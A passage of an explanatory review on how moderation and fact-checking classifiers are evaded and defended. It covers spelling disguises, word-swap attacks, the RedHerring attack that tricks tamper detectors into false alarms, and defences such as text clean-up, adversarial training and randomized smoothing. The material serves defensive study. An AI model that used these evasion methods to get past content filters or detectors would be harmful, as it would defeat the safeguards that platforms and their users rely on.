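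Warren and colleagues identify a weakness in the sceptics' studies. Comparing people who saw a campaign's posts with people who didn't will miss the campaign's effect if the second group heard the same story from a friend or a politician. By that argument, the null results apply only to direct exposure. But this dispute is about whether propaganda works. Even if Storm-1516 has changed the course of the war, it did so through influencers, forged websites and a vice-president, so better classifiers would have made little difference.

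Much other false content doesn't need a disguise either. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025), a study of misinformation on Twitter about the war in Ukraine, describes different users posting variants of the same story, and gives the example of a picture from 2019 or earlier passed off as a recent bombing. A classifier has nothing to detect in an old photograph with a new caption, even if the person who posted it wasn't trying to evade detection.

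The two sides are often talking about different material. Platforms ban massacre videos and adverts for illegal gambling outright, so anyone who wants to publish one has to get it past the screening, and the harm depends on that evasion. Most political falsehoods break no rule, or at worst are labelled and shown to fewer people. Audience size is also a poor measure of the harm from banned material, because a fraudster with 50 readers needs only one of them to send money, while a propagandist with that many has failed.

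## Trials of defences

Researchers usually test a defence in one of two ways. Some save altered posts that fooled the original model and count how many the defended model classifies correctly. Others run the whole attack again on the defended model, which is a harder test and closer to what a persistent attacker would do.

### Undoing disguised spelling

Text clean-up restores disguised words before they reach the classifier. A program replaces look-alike symbols with ordinary letters, deletes invisible characters and closes gaps inside words, so "t a l l e s t" becomes "tallest".

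Bhalerao and colleagues tested two sets of clean-up rules on their dataset of Facebook posts, some of which were engagement bait. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bait post higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. FastText, the older of the two methods in the table, represents a word by its letter sequences.

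| Classifier | Original posts | Altered posts | Altered posts, with clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 |

Clean-up recovered about three quarters of FastText's loss and did not hurt its performance on the original posts. The paper gives more prominence to its own way of representing words, whose score fell only from 0.70 to 0.67 under attack. But that system also used clean-up, while the FastText model in the main comparison did not. With the same clean-up rules, even a FastText model trained on half as many posts scored 0.72 on the altered ones, so these simple rules seem to have been more useful than the new word representation.

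*Baszta* (2026) describes a similar trial on a Polish safety classifier. Six kinds of alteration lowered its average F1 across categories from 0.50 to 0.41. Clean-up recovered 6.9 of the 9 percentage points lost and reduced the share of changed predictions from 8.7 to 3.0 percent. Look-alike letters no longer changed any predictions.

The timing of the clean-up also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), on the related task of detecting AI-written text, found that clean-up worked well when the model was in use but did harm when applied to the training data, because it erased altered examples the model could have learned from. Bhalerao and colleagues cleaned the text at both stages and still saw a gain, probably because their training posts contained few disguises to begin with.

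In both spelling trials, the researchers wrote rules for alterations they knew about. *Baszta* acknowledges that its program reverses changes the team itself made. Someone who knows the rules can choose an alteration they don't cover, or a code word such as "unalive", which has no odd spelling to correct. Broad rules can also damage ordinary writing. Replacing Greek and Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes is fairly safe in Polish posts but would garble posts in Greek or Ukrainian.

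### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples with their correct labels. A classifier trained on misleading posts that contain the misspelling "cuases" should be less likely to miss such posts.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga retrained their toxicity classifiers on a mix of three ordinary texts to every attacked one. They tested the retrained classifiers on stored attacks, nearly all of which had fooled the original models.

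| Classifier and texts | Accuracy on ordinary texts, before | Accuracy on ordinary texts, after | Accuracy on stored attacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Wikipedia comments | 94.9% | 88.7% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia comments | 94.5% | 83.6% | 59.1% |
| BERT, machine-written statements | 82.3% | 82.9% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, machine-written statements | 86.2% | 86.5% | 58.9% |

Retraining did not increase errors on ordinary machine-written statements, but it doubled BERT's errors on ordinary Wikipedia comments and tripled RoBERTa's. Only 7.9 percent of those comments are toxic, so a model that labelled every comment acceptable would have been right 92 percent of the time, more often than either retrained model.

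Another form of adversarial training shifts the model's internal representation of the words in whichever direction raises the error most, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. It uses no attacked texts. On the Wikipedia comments, this brought BERT's accuracy on stored attacks to 43 percent after three passes through the training data, but a fourth pass cut it to 11 percent. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 69 to 12 percent after its second pass. The paper's main comparison uses the best pass for each model, which a platform could identify only if it already had examples of the attacks it would face.

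Results can be much worse when researchers rerun the attack. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained in a similar way, allowing each attack up to 3,000 queries per text. On spam emails, its accuracy stayed at 96 percent under two attacks, but two others that swap words for similar ones cut it from about 97 percent to 57.5 and 51 percent. On film reviews, one of those word-swapping attacks cut it from 94 to 6 percent. On unreliable news, its accuracy never fell below 87 percent.

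An attacker who knows that a model was trained on altered posts can look for a type of change the training didn't cover, and there are many. When Bhalerao and colleagues trained FastText partly on altered posts, its AUC under attack rose only from 0.635 to 0.649. They cite earlier researchers who blamed such small gains on the enormous number of possible disguises. The moderation models tested in EvoHarmBench also gained little from training on real evasive posts.

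Detectors that rely on how news is shared can also learn from simulated attacks. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (2025) reports that training on such attacks improved the detectors' robustness by 41.54 percent on average. But a single program generated the attacks, and a campaign organised differently might not resemble them.

### Tamper detectors and the RedHerring attack

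A tamper detector works alongside the classifier and estimates whether someone has altered a text to fool it. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested three detectors:

- **WDR** removes each word in turn and records how the classifier's output changes. A second model, trained on attacked texts, judges whether the pattern is suspicious.
- **FGWS** replaces rare words with common synonyms, because attackers often rely on unusual words. It reports an attack if the classifier then becomes much less confident in its original answer.
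- **UAPAD** adds a disturbance that is known to upset the classifier. Attacked texts tend to lie close to the boundary between two categories, so their labels change more easily.

Rusert used four datasets: AG News, which contains news stories labelled by topic, and IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2, which contain film reviews labelled positive or negative. Rusert counts four classifiers but names five (ALBERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, BERT and T5), and used three or four on each dataset. When an ordinary synonym attack had altered half of the texts, the detectors were between 56 and 94 percent accurate.

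RedHerring attacks the detector and leaves the classifier's answer correct. It finds the word that most influences the classifier and uses a language model to generate a word to insert beside it. It keeps an insertion that makes the detector report an attack without changing the classifier's label. In one film review, "immaculate" became "generally immaculate". The table shows how far each detector's accuracy fell, in percentage points, averaged over three classifiers.

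| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 26 | 48 | 45 |
| IMDB | 20 | 71 | 21 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 70 | 49 |
| SST-2 | 55 | 60 | 41 |

The classifiers became slightly more accurate because RedHerring rejects any word that would make them misclassify the text. The detectors for T5, which Rusert tested separately on two of the datasets, fared no better, and their accuracy fell by 68 to 80 points.

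Rusert counts all of these reports as false alarms, although someone had altered the text. Rusert argues that a moderator who sees a correct label beside a warning of an attack will blame the detector. Three annotators labelled 120 texts with both outputs in front of them. They agreed with the detector on 87 percent of untouched texts, 67 percent of texts from the ordinary attack and 41 percent of RedHerring texts. This shows disagreement in a single session. It is still a prediction that staff would lose trust over months and that a company would then switch the detector off.

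The attack also needs scores from both models, and it has to get past the classifier to be worthwhile. In Rusert's set-up, the platform can reject a post as soon as the classifier catches it, so a hateful post that the classifier labels correctly might never reach the detector. In the more plausible version, a spammer sends many harmless messages that trigger the detector, to waste staff time.

Rusert's fix is a confidence check. If the detector reports an attack but the classifier's confidence is above a set threshold, the system ignores the report. This works because ordinary attacks usually lower the classifier's confidence, while RedHerring avoids doing so. On AG News, with a threshold of about 0.9, the check raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 35 to 83 percent but lowered its detection of the ordinary attack from 97 to 89 percent. WDR improved somewhat less, and Rusert left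 out UAPAD because it doesn't produce a proper score.

An attacker who knows about the check could aim for a confident mistake instead of a narrow one, and the system would then ignore the detector's correct warning, but Rusert didn't test this. Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts was a weaker remedy, as a new round of the attack still left it only 12 to 16 percent accurate on film reviews.

These detectors raise too many false alarms for a large platform. WDR and FGWS wrongly flagged 11 to 20 percent of untouched AG News stories as tampered with. At that rate, a platform with 10 million posts a day would get more than a million false alarms daily.

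### Guarantees for a limited number of edits

All of the defences above might fail against a new attack, but randomized smoothing offers a guarantee. The system makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes random words from each, classifies all the copies and takes a vote.

Let p be the share of words deleted and r the number of words an attacker has changed. A copy loses all of the changed words with probability p^r, and the attacker has no influence on how the classifier judges such a copy. At worst, the attacker controls the remaining share, 1 − p^r, and moves those votes from the winning label to the runner-up. The verdict is therefore safe as long as

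winner's lead > 2 × (1 − p^r).

If the system deletes 90 percent of words and the winning label takes the vote by 95 percent to 5, the verdict is safe against up to five changed words. With a unanimous vote, the limit rises only to six. Because the system estimates the vote from a sample, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, usually 95 percent.

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) proved guarantees of this kind for any mixture of added, removed and replaced words. AdaptDel, by mostly the same team, deletes more words from longer texts. The table compares CERT-ED with the stronger version of AdaptDel.

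| Texts | Average length | Accuracy with no defence | CERT-ED, accuracy | CERT-ED, average edits covered | AdaptDel, accuracy | AdaptDel, average edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.8% | 5.0 | 96.9% | 12.4 |
| Unreliable news | 270 words | 99.2% | 98.2% | 4.9 | 95.1% | 10.7 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2.4 | 88.1% | 2.8 |
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 words | 69.3% | 58.6% | 0.8 | 56.2% | 0.8 |

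The *AdaptDel* paper reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of altered texts a guarantee covers. That number grows enormously with each extra altered word, and for spam the practical gain is about seven more altered words.

A guarantee covering twelve words out of 228 is useful against an attacker who has to keep most of a message intact. AdaptDel kept at least 93.5 percent accuracy on spam under all five rerun attacks. But social media posts are often short. On news items averaging 38 words, CERT-ED's median guarantee was two words. If a system deleted 90 percent of the 11-word Eiffel Tower caption, most copies would contain at most two words.

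Knowing how the defence works doesn't help anyone break the guarantee, but an attacker can make more changes than it covers, for example by paraphrasing a post or respelling every word. The guarantee also covers edits that change a post's meaning. A classifier guaranteed against any five edits will give the same verdict after the author adds "not" or deletes the only insult, so a strong guarantee can keep a post blocked after its author has made it acceptable. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a version for large language models that replaces random words with similar ones instead of deleting them, which should make each copy easier to understand.

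The defence takes a lot of computation because the classifier has to run thousands of times on each text. AdaptDel took about 1.9 seconds per spam email on a data-centre processor. At that speed, 10 million emails a day would require about 215 such processors running continuously, though shorter posts would take less time.

### Thirteen of 53 attacks on fact-checking

Liu and colleagues counted tested defences against each attack on automated fact-checking in their 2025 survey.

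| Target | Known attacks | Attacks with a tested defence |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 38 | 10 |
| Evidence | 13 | 2 |
| Matched pairs of claims and evidence | 2 | 1 |
| All | 53 | 13 |

For seven of the ten defended attacks on claims, the defence is a single 2020 system built by the CUNLP team, which had also competed in the FEVER contest as an attacker. For the other three, the defence is CLEVER. Although CLEVER was designed to reduce bias in the training data, it also improved BERT's accuracy on reworded claims by around 10 points.

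The survey lists a defence against claims that require multi-step reasoning about dates, but later lists this attack as unsolved. Other defences often brought modest gains. The earliest method for discouraging models from guessing from a claim's wording raised BERT's accuracy by 3.3 points on pairs designed to defeat such guesses, and two later methods raised it by more than 7.5 points.

Researchers have since added both attacks and defences, so the share may have risen or fallen. Wei and colleagues reviewed the field in July 2026 but didn't update the count. They found defences aimed at fabricated evidence, reworded claims and documents planted to mislead a system about a known claim. Some trace a wrong answer to the document that caused it. Others judge each document separately before combining the results, although Wu and colleagues found that a simple vote of this kind made their ADMIT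 attack more successful. GLAD, the evidence filter from the Galway study, is another defence added since the count.

Wei and colleagues found no defence aimed directly at planted documents that work across many topics, attacks that push good evidence out of search results, or long campaigns run by coordinated accounts. These attacks are closer to how the Pravda network and Storm-1516 operate than most of the 13 attacks with a tested defence.

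### Limits, penalties and shared lists

Platforms can also make evasion harder without changing the model. The public evidence on these measures is thinner, and most of it comes from observation or simulation.

**Limits on repeated attempts** stop an attacker from searching for a working attack on the platform itself, but they do much less against one who practises on a substitute system, as DECEIVE-AFC does. Laboratory trials rarely set limits as low as a platform might.

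**Account penalties** have had some use on real platforms. Twitch banned Shukla and colleagues' test accounts, and Tieba and Weibo acted against advertisers' accounts. Neither study shows how much evasion the penalties prevented, because neither had a comparison without them. Attackers respond by buying or hijacking more accounts, and the theory of query costs suggests that whether this is worthwhile depends largely on the price of a new account.

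**Delayed or vague feedback** gives an attacker less to learn from. The closest thing to a controlled test comes from He and colleagues, whose attack worked less well when it couldn't use a fact-checking system's published reasoning to choose its targets. An attacker can work around poor feedback by using several accounts to compare what stays up. Vagueness also harms honest users, who can't correct or appeal a decision that nobody has explained.

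Reduced distribution hides the moderation decision, because users can't easily tell whether a post was restricted or just unpopular. However, a determined attacker can post the same message from several accounts and compare the view counts. Reduced distribution can also lead people with acceptable posts to disguise their words, as some TikTok creators did.

**Sharing known material** lets one platform block what another has already found. Large companies exchange fingerprints of terrorist videos through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. The Christchurch video was a severe public test of fingerprint matching, which stopped most copies but not all. An edit that defeats the match on one platform may defeat it on every platform that shares the list, and a picture wrongly added to the list can disappear from all of them.

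### Human review and the cost of wrongful flags

Human reviewers can correct a model's mistakes if they are sent the posts it classifies with low confidence, but attackers can exploit this by flooding the reviewers, as RedHerring might, or by feeding false comments to the model, as Lu and colleagues did. The main constraint is how many posts people would have to read.

Suppose users publish 10 million posts and 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000, break the rules. A classifier that detects 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable posts produces these results:

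| | Posts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 9,990,000 | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

About 92 percent of the flagged posts are acceptable. Checking all 108,900 by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take about 907 hours, or 113 eight-hour shifts. If the platform removed them all automatically, it would take down 11 acceptable posts for every violation.

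A stricter threshold wrongly flags more posts for each violation it catches. Suppose it raised detection to 95 percent of violations and wrongful flags to 2 percent of acceptable posts. The platform would catch 500 more violations and flag another 99,900 acceptable posts, or about 200 for each extra violation. That might be worthwhile for videos of a massacre, but it would be hard to justify for mild insults.

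Moderation errors affect some groups more than others. Furniturewala and Zubiaga cite earlier research in which classifiers disproportionately labelled comments involving marginalised identities as toxic. Tests of commercial services and of Twitch found a similar pattern, and Meta's employees have raised a related concern about languages other than English.

An average can hide such a difference. Suppose 5 percent of the acceptable posts mention a minority group, and the classifier wrongly flags 10 percent of those. The overall rate could still be 1 percent, but these posts would account for half of the 99,900 wrongful flags, and the rate for the other acceptable posts would be only about 0.5 percent.

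Appeals can restore a wrongly removed post, but the user has to notice the removal, make the case and wait. For a creator who earns money from views, a successful appeal may come too late to recover the lost income.
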